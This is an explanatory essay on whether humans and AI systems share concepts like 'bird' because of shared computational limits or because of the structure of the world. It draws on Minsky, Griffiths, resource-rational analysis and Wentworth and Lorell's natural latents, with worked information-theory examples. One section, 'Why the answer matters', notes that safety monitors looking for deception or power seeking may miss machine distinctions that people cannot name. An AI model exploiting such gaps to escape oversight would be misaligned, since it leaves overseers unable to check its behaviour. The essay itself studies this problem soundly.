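# Whether shared concepts depend on shared computational limits

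## The question and the ideas it needs

People and AI systems often sort the world into similar categories, such as *bird*. A concept is a grouping or variable that lets a mind or a model treat different situations as alike, and a system's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to model the world. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, yet anyone who hears it can guess that the animal has feathers, lays eggs and probably flies. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) opens with this example of a category that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, also form such categories.

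Why do people and language models share the concept *bird*? *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people on different continents also form concepts they can recognise in one another, with nobody coordinating them. The obvious explanation for a language model is that it learned *bird* from human writing. A less obvious one is limited storage. Smith and Medin (1981) observe that one summary of birds can replace separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet canary, which greatly reduces what a mind has to store. If people and machines both have limited storage, perhaps they end up with the same summaries.

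### The argument from limits

Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Finite minds must compress. They cannot track every detail, so they group things.
2. Minds with similar limits compress alike, and so arrive at similar concepts.
3. Therefore minds with looser limits will stop being alike, and a system with far more memory and computation than a person will stop using human concepts.

Versions of all three have been published. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected people and extraterrestrials to think in similar ways because every problem-solver faces the same ultimate limits on space, time and materials, though he called his own arguments for this "very weak". *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed human simplification to bounded computation and suggested that richer computation lessens the need for it.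 The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, comes close to the conclusion when he says that AI systems that escape human constraints may lack traits that people associate with intelligence.

However, the conclusion does not follow. Shared limits could be sufficient for shared concepts without being necessary, since minds with different limits might form the same concepts. To be valid, the argument would need the premise that *only* minds with similar limits compress alike. That is a much stronger claim, and the need to compress does not support it on its own.

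Another well-known possible cause of shared concepts is the structure of the perceived world. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1978) explained human categories by combining this structure with cognitive economy, the principle that an organism wants a great deal of information about its surroundings while using few of its finite resources. In the perceived world, for example, wings go with feathers more often than with fur. A mind with a thousand times the memory could still detect that correlation and benefit from it. Rosch added that the structure depends on who perceives it. A dog's world includes smells that people cannot detect, and a bat's or a bee's differs even more from ours.

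Writers on the subject disagree about why concepts are shared. Some explain it by shared computational limits, others by the structure of the world, and others by shared goals, senses and training text. A fourth group expects stronger systems to stop using human concepts whatever the explanation. This prediction may be true even if an argument for it is invalid, but it would then need other support.

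### Four limits, and how tight they are

"Limits" covers several things that can vary independently. Memory is how much a system can store. Computing steps are the operations it can carry out before it has to act. Data is the experience available for it to learn from, and communication is what it can pass to other systems. Griffiths discusses computation, communication and time, and he treats scarce data as a consequence of scarce time, since a human life holds well under a million hours of experience.

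His example of the Rubik's cube shows why memory should be considered separately. Computers have worked out the shortest solution from any position, which never takes more than 20 moves, and these solutions are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work in stages, such as completing one side, and the whole method fits in a short booklet. The concept of "a finished side" is useful to someone who cannot store the table or search all the way to the end, but a solver with the table doesn't need it. Cases like this make the argument from limits appealing.

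The gaps in data and communication are at least as wide. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of uninterrupted speech. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly into another. People can't do this, and Griffiths sees that limit as part of the reason they have teaching and language. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) divides the constraints differently, into observation, computation and action. Under that division, two systems that take in equal amounts of experience can still face different constraints if their senses are quite different.

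Every physical system is resource-bounded, meaning that its memory, computing steps, data and communication are finite. A pocket calculator and a data centre are both resource-bounded, but systems share limits only if those limits are of the same kind and of similar size. Minsky's ultimate constraints establish only that everyone has some limit, which implies that everyone must compress but not that everyone compresses alike.

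Greater ability also doesn't always mean greater distance from human constraints. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes to measure the two separately. Griffiths gives the example of an autonomous space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which might need to think somewhat as people do. A system can also have one limit loosened while others stay tight. For example, a model trained on more text than any person could read may still have to answer within a second. Any prediction about "looser limits" therefore has to specify which limits are loosened.

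### Counting what a concept keeps

Information theory supplies a way to measure what a concept costs and what it preserves. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of an uncertain outcome X as

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible outcome x. The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or of any question with two equally likely answers.

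Suppose that a camera in a wood photographs four animals equally often:

| Animal | Kind | Active | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | bird | by day | yes |
| Owl | bird | by night | yes |
| Squirrel | mammal | by day | no |
| Bat | mammal | by night | yes |

Before looking at a photograph, an observer faces four equally likely possibilities, so the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are more likely than others. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it would be 1.75 bits. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* shows how to encode the outcomes in that many bits on average by giving the most common outcome the shortest code.

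Now someone tells the observer that the animal is a bird. Two possibilities remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Between the label "bird or mammal" and the identity of the animal it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Shannon proved that the quantity is never negative: on average, knowing one thing cannot make another more uncertain.

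The same label can be compared with particular facts about the animal. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it has feathers, and the label removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. There is also 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the animal is active by day or by night, but the label removes none of it, so the mutual information is zero. The label reduces the uncertainty about whether the animal has wings from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.5, so the mutual information is about 0.31 bits.

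This small example shows a gap in the claim that similar limits produce similar concepts. The label "by day or by night" also takes exactly one bit. If two minds each have room for a single bit, one could sort the animals by kind and preserve information about feathers, while the other could sort them by when they are active and preserve that instead. Equal limits lead to the same concepts only if the two minds also need to preserve the same information. Entropy doesn't determine which information that is, because Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory. Rate-distortion theory, which relates the number of bits used to the error that remains, requires someone to specify first what counts as an error.

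### Refined, redrawn and alien concepts

If the mind that sorts by kind gains a second bit, it might split *bird* into *robin* and *owl*, and *mammal* into *squirrel* and *bat*. These are refined concepts. They subdivide the older ones and leave the old boundary in place, so anyone who has the fine categories can recover the coarse ones. The mind might instead adopt *night animal*, which groups the owl with the bat. This is a redrawn concept. It cuts across the older boundary, though people can still explain it in older terms, in this case with two words. Both kinds of change are ordinary in human inquiry. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* notes that concepts there split, merge, acquire new names and shift their boundaries.

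An alien concept is one that people cannot express or learn with any practical amount of effort. In principle, a person could define almost any grouping by listing its members. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with N possible internal states has 2 to the power N ways of marking some states as in and the rest as out. With only 300 states, that number exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real network has vastly more states, so most of the lists would be too long to be practical. Nearly all these groupings are arbitrary, however, and the network doesn't use them. The count therefore shows that there is room for alien concepts, but not that any network has one.

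Usage of the word "alien" varies. Pierucci and colleagues separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but can understand once they see them, from distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Only the second sort could be alien in the strict sense, and only if people could not acquire the missing concept with effort. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe certain chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which the strict definition would not count as alien. A concept can also be alien to some and not to others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about verbal descriptions. Whether words can convey a concept depends on who has to use them, so words may convey to people a concept that they cannot convey to one family of language models. The reverse presumably holds as well.

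### Representations, and agreeing on what is alike

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph of a robin, into a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. Each number is the activity of one unit in the network. The pattern of activity is the network's representation of the photograph, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Under the definition that Pierucci and colleagues use, a network represents *birds*, rather than just one photograph, only if some feature of its activity reliably tracks a regularity across many inputs and the network uses that feature in its computation. It would be good evidence that a network represents birds if a certain combination of numbers rose whenever a bird appeared, and if the network responded as if to a bird when researchers artificially raised that combination.

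Two networks may have lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. So researchers show both networks the same photographs and compare distances within each network to see which photographs produce nearby points. For example, the networks agree about the robin if both place it closest to the owl, and disagree if one places it closest to the bat instead. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes growing similarity between models as increasing agreement on which datapoints are neighbours. The degree of agreement is called representational similarity. Researchers can also include people in the comparison by asking them to rate how alike pairs of things seem.

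Two networks can be highly similar without either being intelligible to people. Pierucci and colleagues observe that separately trained systems could learn the same distinction and people could still lack an adequate description of it.

### Why the answer matters

Hewitt and colleagues treat interpreting an AI system and instructing it as one problem of communication. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping regions. Words may work for concepts in the overlap. Outside it, a person may give an instruction that matches no concept the machine uses, or the machine may act on a distinction nobody thought to look for. Safety monitoring can miss such distinctions because monitors search for categories that people can specify, such as deception or power seeking.

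Refined concepts would cause little trouble here, since an instruction about birds would still refer to birds. Redrawn concepts would need explanation and some care about borderline cases. Alien concepts could be much worse. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) considers an extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts fits into a powerful system's ontology. He argues that the system then cannot reliably follow instructions, because it cannot represent what the words mean, and that attempts to read its internal activity yield weak rules of thumb at best. If most human concepts do translate, and the translations are reasonably short, reliable instruction-following and reading the system's internal activity both become feasible again.

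Some of the concepts that an AI might not share with people are themselves about limits. A comment under Wentworth's post suggests that an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", since easiness is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Someone who asks such a system to keep its plans easy to understand would be relying on a concept that people have because thinking is hard for them.

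## The case that shared limits produce shared concepts

Minsky expected every intelligence to have some notion of effort because, wherever it evolved, it would run short of space, time and materials and would need to keep track of what it used. He based two arguments on this, which he called "economics" and "sparseness", and they support different conclusions.

### Thing, cause and goal

The economics argument is about what a mind needs to manage scarce resources. Minsky thought the concept of a thing was indispensable for managing space and the substances in it, and the concept of a goal for managing time. He added the concept of a cause because an animal that knows what causes an event can work out which actions would bring it about.

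Minsky's case for the concept *thing* starts from the fact that a scene with 50 features has 2 to the power 50 subsets of features, or about a quadrillion. A creature that treated each subset as a separate situation would never meet the same situation twice, so it could not learn from experience. Grouping features into objects makes some of the subsets predictable and lets the creature apply what it learned from one tree to the next. The concept of a cause helps in a similar way. When many small effects interact, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and the only remedy Minsky saw was to describe the situation in parts chosen so that the effects of an action mostly stay within one part.

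Minsky argued that dividing a scene into things lets an animal use the same brain machinery on each of them in turn. The animal then needs less machinery, all of which requires food and makes it clumsier. This was his answer to an imaginary critic who objected that aliens might instead perceive whole scenes at once.

This is a good argument that finite minds must group, and it covers a very wide range of limits. A million times more memory would let the creature list the subsets of a scene with 70 features instead of 50, so it would still have to group in scenes with more features. But the argument doesn't show which groups a mind will form. Two minds could both have the concept of a thing and still divide the same wood into different things.

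### Simple ideas come first

Minsky's sparseness argument is about which ideas a search will find. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to explore all possible Turing machines, idealised computers that each follow a finite set of rules, and got through the first few thousand. Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most became stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, again and again. Minsky saw this as a seed of arithmetic and named them A-machines. He argued that a machine that did something close to counting, but not identical, would have to be so much more complicated that a search would find many A-machines first.

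Minsky's explanation is that a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are too few small sets to produce every slight variation on those consequences. This is why arithmetic is rigid. As a schoolboy, he tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and every attempt failed. Treating two different numbers as equal also fails. If 139 equals 145, then 6 must be zero and 4 plus 5 must be 3, so the system is useless for keeping track of real objects.

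This argument does not require the searchers to have the same limits. Suppose one can test a thousand machines and another a trillion. If both start with the smallest, both find counting early, and the second continues searching for longer. Sparseness is therefore a reason to expect shared concepts even between minds with very different resources, and it does not support the premise that *only* similar limits lead to similar concepts.

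The evidence for Minsky's sparseness argument is thin. A few thousand machines is a small sample, and arithmetic is the only example Minsky works out. The order of the search also depends on the notation, since a process that takes few rules in one notation may take many in another. Sparseness predicts only which ideas a search finds first, and a searcher with time to spare might later replace them with something more complicated that works better.

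When Minsky's critic asks about aliens who have evolved far beyond people, Minsky replies that communication may be infeasible, and that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, while beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things allow all kinds of variations. He hoped the bookkeeping of space and time would remain as a sort of "universal currency". He thus allowed that advanced minds might drift away from human concepts because their concerns would change and their ideas would grow complicated, which could happen with or without looser limits.

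### Putting a price on thinking

Minsky had no formula for how a limit shapes a concept. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, supply one. They ask which mental procedure makes the best use of a particular brain, and answer with a trade-off:

h* = the procedure h in H that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)].

Here H is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, u(result) is the usefulness of the resulting judgement or decision, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The cost is the time and mental resources that the procedure takes away from other uses. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and development have already solved most of this problem, so people do not have to solve it each time they think, which would itself take effort.

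In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the penalty for computation is simply λN, where N is the number of planning operations and λ is the penalty for each. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) applies the same trade-off to representations. The value of a simplified picture of a task is the usefulness of the plan a person makes with it, minus the number of effects the picture includes.

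The best concept can change as computation gets easier. Suppose a warden looks after the robin, owl, squirrel and bat from the earlier example. The warden can sort them by kind, by when they are active, by both, or not at all. Telling a bird from a mammal takes one operation, while finding out when an animal is active takes three.

| Sorting | Operations | Average reward | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
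| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird or mammal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − λ |
| Day or night | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 3λ |
| Both | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 4λ |

If the penalty per operation is above 0.5, the warden does best not to sort the animals at all. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it is best to sort them by kind. Between 0.1 and 0.2, it is best to sort them by day and night instead, which puts the owl with the bat. Below 0.1, it is best to use both distinctions, which gives each animal its own category. So as the penalty falls below 0.5, the warden first redraws the categories and then refines them. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that this can happen.

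The best concept also depends on the rewards. In Lieder and Griffiths's example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible ones, and people's representations should reflect that. An animal with an identical brain but immunity to the poison would have less reason to distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, charge for information instead of operations. Their decision-maker maximises

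E[U] − (1/β) I(X;Y),

where U is the reward, I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the situation and the action, and 1/β is the price of that information. In their first example, two tasks come up equally often. Each has a specialised action worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and there is also a compromise action worth 0.7 in both. Always choosing the right specialised action takes one bit, so it beats the compromise only if a bit costs less than 0.3. The decision-maker can do a little better by processing only part of a bit and accepting some mistakes. In the simulation, specialising remains worthwhile until 1/β reaches about 0.55, which is about 0.38 per bit because the formula uses natural logarithms. Above that price, the decision-maker treats the two tasks as one. Genewein and Braun conclude that limited processing capacity is what produces abstraction.

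Their other example complicates this conclusion. Each of its three tasks rewards certain patterns of black and white cells on a small grid, and every pattern that is best in the first task is also among the best in the second. Even when the penalty for using information is small, the decision-maker responds identically to those two tasks and differently only to the third, because telling the first two apart would bring no extra reward. Groupings that ignore differences irrelevant to the decision therefore survive a large fall in the penalty on computation. With no penalty at all, there would be no reason either to group the two tasks or to separate them.

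Lieder and Griffiths report work on planning in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, though their steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. This suggests that quite different strategies can do almost equally well. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that in such cases adaptation need not settle on the best one. This is a problem for the case from shared limits, because two minds with the same limits and goals could still end up with different concepts if several are nearly as good.

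Researchers also risk circular reasoning when they estimate a person's limits from behaviour, as they often do, because with enough freedom to choose the limits they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring the limits independently but admit that this remains difficult. A coarse concept is also weak evidence of a tight limit. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes a task in which people pick out the dominant colour in an array of circles. They may keep only the likeliest of four colours if that is enough for the task, even if they could have kept track of how likely each one is.

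### What three human limits explain

Griffiths extends this approach from single decisions to human intelligence as a whole, much of which he derives from limits on time, computation and communication.

People have limited time, so they have limited data to learn from. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. Learning from a few examples requires strong inductive biases, meaning everything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied many of these biases, much as engineers train a model on a large body of data before giving it a specific task.

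This limit can also keep learners from agreeing. Suppose two learners are estimating what share of a certain kind of mushroom is poisonous. One starts as if it had already seen ten, eight of them poisonous, and the other as if it had seen ten, two of them poisonous. Both then examine the same ten mushrooms, five of which are poisonous, and their estimates become 65% and 35%. If they had instead examined 1,000 mushrooms, half of them poisonous, their estimates would be 50.3% and 49.7%. When data is scarce, learners agree only if they also have similar biases, and more data brings their estimates closer.

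Griffiths traces teaching, language and the division of labour to limited communication. He also cites research suggesting that languages may build sentences out of reusable parts because there is little time to pass knowledge on. Systems that can transfer their internal states directly might not need these habits.

Griffiths derives subgoals from limited computation and considers them unnecessary for intelligence as such. This seems to contradict Minsky, who listed subgoals among the ingredients that intelligent aliens could be expected to use. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal, which is how Griffiths explains why Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien. Lieder and Griffiths extend the argument to goals themselves, a concept Minsky thought every intelligence must have. They argue that an agent with unlimited computation would have no reason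 to have goals, because it would score every possible outcome and pick the best action.

Minsky was writing about finite minds, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The important question is how much computation a mind needs before it can do without subgoals. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps with 10 options at each. A system that checks every sequence must check 10²⁰. If it knows good subgoals along the way, it can split the problem into four stages of five steps and check only 400,000 sequences. A computer a million times faster could extend the exhaustive search by only six steps in the same time. As computers get faster, subgoals therefore soon become unnecessary for short problems, but they stay valuable for long ones even on machines far more powerful than any that exist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that systems well above human level will remain subject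 to physical limits and to limits on how efficiently any system can solve certain problems.

### A table or a booklet

The Rubik's cube is Griffiths's clearest example of a concept that depends on a limit. Replacing the booklet of human methods, which gives 50-move solutions, with a lookup table that needs at most 20 moves would take far more memory.

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. One byte can record the best next move from each position, so a complete table would take up about 43 million terabytes. A human method with 300 memorised sequences of 20 moves needs about 6,000 bytes. The table saves about 30 moves per solution, so for someone who wants to solve the cube once, it is better only if saving one move is worth more than 1.4 million terabytes of storage. For a billion solutions, the storage per move saved falls to 1.4 gigabytes, and the table begins to look reasonable.

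*Finished side* is thus useful across a huge range of limits, but not when storage is almost free or the solver will use the table an enormous number of times. A machine with a great deal of memory, but not enough for the table, would still have to group positions somehow, though it might not group them by finished sides.

The cube is also a single puzzle with fixed rules, so the table is of no help with anything else. Many human concepts earn their keep by being reusable. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, argues that human limits drove much of the invention of mathematical concepts for this reason. John Napier, who published his logarithms in 1614, complained of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions, and his method replaced them with additions and subtractions. Aenugu's rule is that a new concept is worth looking for when

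expected cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < expected cost of carrying on without it.

If the concept is reusable, the time it saves adds up over many problems. If finding it takes 600 hours and it cuts each calculation from two hours to half an hour, it makes up for the search time after 400 calculations. If every operation, including the search, were a thousand times faster, the break-even point would still be 400 calculations, because the search time and the time saved per calculation would shrink by the same factor. Faster computation changes the choice of concept only if it speeds up some operations more than others, or if the effort becomes too small to matter.

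Calculators made multiplication as easy as addition, and tables of logarithms went out of use, but people still use the concept of a logarithm. The formula for entropy, for example, contains one. People can invent a concept to get around a limit and then find it useful for unrelated reasons.

Aenugu also treats small working memory as an advantage in itself. A person who can consider only a few items at a time has to arrange items in levels. With groups of 10, a search through a million items takes about 60 comparisons, provided that the label on each group shows whether the target is inside. But this saving does not depend on a small memory, because grouping helps any system that needs time or computation to examine each item, including one that could hold all million items at once. Aenugu's historical cases don't establish the cause either, since, as she acknowledges, nobody has shown that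 boredom makes people restructure their ideas.

### Which limits current models share

In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) also trace abstraction to human limits. They contrast people with AI systems, which they say face virtually no restrictions on data, time, computing power or energy. That claim is too strong, since they also note that new data is becoming scarce, and the three limits Griffiths names apply to current models to very different degrees.

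Limits on time and data are loose while a model is being trained but can be tight afterwards. A model adapting to a new user may have only a few examples of what that user wants. Griffiths expects machine learning to look more like human learning in such settings.

Language models have more computation than people do, but it is still finite. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Griffiths counts more than twice as many tokens in its training text, so it could hardly have stored everything. Models also have a context window, which limits how much text they can take into account at once. It holds far more than the few items in a person's working memory, but *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that people reason about matters such as retirement over spans of time that exceed it. Energy limits both people and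 models, though the human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

The gap between humans and machines is widest in communication. *From AGI to ASI* lists the ability to copy an AI system together with its memory state as one of the advantages of machines. But the copy is another instance of the same system. A model still needs words or some other shared code to work with people or with a model of a different design.

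Griffiths notes that a machine would face all three human limits together if it had to be self-contained, work in real time and handle a wide range of tasks. Most machines avoid at least one of these demands. Language models are far from human conditions in other ways too. *Artificial Agency Program* mentions their effectively superhuman memory for patterns in text and their weak connection to physical action. Like people, they have to use limited resources efficiently, but their limits are not similar in size to human ones.

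Language models have the concept *bird* even though their limits differ from people's, which seems to show that similar concepts don't require similar limits. Aenugu has a good reply in the case of mathematics. Language models learned from centuries of work shaped by human limits, and they adopted its symbols and ideas. Similarly, people may have grouped robins and owls under *bird* because human memory is limited, and the models may have learned the concept from them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a system that has different limits and learned about the world without human descriptions.

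## The case that the structure of the world fixes the concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that there is a discrete set of good ways to summarize the world, and that any sufficiently general agent ends up using them. He would therefore expect a system with different computational limits to arrive at much the same concepts as people, even if it learned without human descriptions. If he is right, people and machines share the concept *bird* because both learned it from the same world.

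### Summaries that matter at a distance

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away. Human-compatibility means that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth treats convergence as a mathematical claim and the other two as empirical.

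Someone waiting at the bottom of a hill can use a sled's position and speed to predict when it will arrive. The arrangement of snow crystals on the runners also affects the sled, but noise swamps those effects long before the sled reaches the bottom. Any observer at that distance, however much memory it has, therefore has good reason to track the speed and ignore the crystals.

The hypothesis also requires the good summaries to be discrete, with gaps between them. An observer could track the sled's speed and its temperature, but could also track the speed plus twice the temperature, or plus three times the temperature, and so on. If minds chose arbitrary mixtures like these, two minds would rarely choose the same one. Minsky's sparseness principle was a similar claim about simple procedures, while Wentworth's hypothesis is about the physical world.

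Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) examines when concepts are guaranteed to match. It begins with a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures. Yet concepts seem to match in practice. Babies, for example, learn new words from a handful of examples. There are about a quadrillion possible groups among just 50 objects, so a baby must have ruled out nearly all of them before hearing the word.

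Wentworth and Lorell also mention the concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, and evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks are converging on one representation of the world. None of this singles out the world as the cause, because babies all have human brains and most of the networks learned from human text and pictures.

### Two agents and two photographs

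Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same environment. Both models contain observables, which the agents can see, and latent variables, which they cannot see directly but use to explain the observables. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may use quite different latent variables to explain them.

Suppose two cameras in different parts of the wood with the robin, owl, squirrel and bat each photograph one animal a day. On half of the days only birds are about, and on the other half only mammals. Each camera photographs one of that day's two species at random, independently of the other camera. X₁ is the animal the first camera photographs, and X₂ is the animal the second photographs.

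Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent Λ might satisfy. Under *mediation*, the latent explains everything the observables have in common, so once an agent knows Λ, neither observable gives any more information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Under *redundancy*, an agent can work out the latent from either observable alone:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

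A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In the wood, several variables satisfy one or neither:

| Variable | Bits | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information at all | 0 | no | yes |
| First animal is active by day or by night | 1 | no | no |
| Bird or mammal | 1 | yes | yes |
| The first animal itself | 2 | yes | no |

The labels "bird or mammal" and "day or night" each take one bit, so entropy alone gave no reason to prefer either. The correlation between the cameras favors "bird or mammal", because either photograph reveals the kind of animal and the photographs have nothing else in common. If day animals had appeared only on some days and night animals only on others, "day or night" would have been the natural latent instead.

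Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium in a closed container. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one small region that still contains a great many molecules. Regions that are not too close together have almost nothing else in common, because molecular motion is chaotic. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the regions.

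### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy means that Λ′ can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so the two results are independent too. Results that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

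The theorem also holds approximately:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε_med is the information the observables still share once Λ is known, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, respectively.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At first, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because both batches usually have the same majority. They are likely to differ only when the coin is almost fair, which with 1,000 flips means a bias within about 0.03 of one half. That range has a prior probability of about 6% and roughly one bit of uncertainty, so the average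 uncertainty across all biases should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this error to both batches and conclude that the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, which makes ε₁ = 0 and leaves only ε₂ = 0.058.

The majority result is not a natural latent. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and "mostly heads" does not explain why the two counts are so close.

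### What the guarantee covers

If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so it is a function of any mediator Bob uses, whatever else that mediator contains. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if Alice's latent is a mediator and is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob might use, it must be natural. Bob could use the raw data X₁ as his latent, or the raw data X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

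The theorem's guarantee applies in only one direction. If *bird or mammal* is natural, then an AI whose latents satisfy mediation has enough information to recover it. But the AI may also have many latents that people cannot recover from theirs, so the theorem does not rule out alien concepts.

If both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, but the agents can still divide the information differently. Suppose both cameras always photograph the same species on a given day, so that the natural latent is the species. Alice might describe the species by its kind and by when it is active. Bob might describe it by its kind and by a label that groups the robin with the bat and the owl with the squirrel. Either description identifies the species, so each agent can translate the other's. Yet Bob's second label is a redrawn concept from Alice's point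 of view.

This leaves a gap between the theorem and the discrete set of summaries in the hypothesis, which other observables might fill. If sound recordings from two parts of the wood have only the kind of animal in common, then kind is a natural latent over the recordings, but Bob's second label is not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those latents. They acknowledge that working out which words refer to which latents is still hard.

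### Where limits enter

The theorem does not assume any limit on memory or computation, shared or otherwise. It applies even if Bob keeps the raw data, because an agent that stores both photographs in full has a mediator, and that mediator determines whether the animals were birds.

But an agent that can recover a concept need not use it. Someone with a complete list of the molecules in a room and their speeds could calculate the temperature, but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell appeal to limited bandwidth to explain why agents would represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict some observables from others, and can pass only a limited amount of information between them, will often do best to pass on the natural latent.

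In the wood, if a system can pass on only one bit from the first photograph to predict the second, it should pass on the kind. "Day or night" would also fit in one bit but would be useless for the prediction. With two bits, the system could pass on the whole first photograph and predict equally well. The bandwidth limit would then no longer give it a reason to represent *bird* separately, though it could still work out the kind when needed.

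Recording the temperature of a gas to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits. Storing even one bit for each of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules in a cubic metre of air would take some three trillion terabytes. Systems whose capacities differ by a factor of a billion would all have reason to use temperature. The bandwidth argument therefore needs agents to have *some* limit, but not similar limits. This is a much weaker premise than the claim that only minds with similar limits compress alike.

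Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to track natural latents that does not involve bandwidth. A natural latent is the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must not depend too heavily on any one input has reason to track it. If one camera fails, the other still reveals the kind of animal. This reason would remain if the system had more memory, because memory does not make the cameras more reliable.

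Wentworth and Lorell offer both as intuitive arguments about what systems will "often" do, not as theorems. Both arguments also assume that the agent needs to predict the observables in question, whatever its goals are. This assumption is related to Wentworth's dispute with Alfred Harwood over *Abstractions are not Natural*.

### When the stronger system predicts better

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions seems badly suited to a person and a much stronger AI, since better prediction is part of what makes a system stronger. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the agents have to agree only about the chosen observables. They compare this with the change from Newton's theory of gravity to general relativity, which gives nearly the same predictions in the situations where Newton's theory worked well. If Newtonian concepts are natural latents over observables in those situations,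 and the new theory's latents fully explain how those observables are related, then the old concepts must be functions of the new ones.

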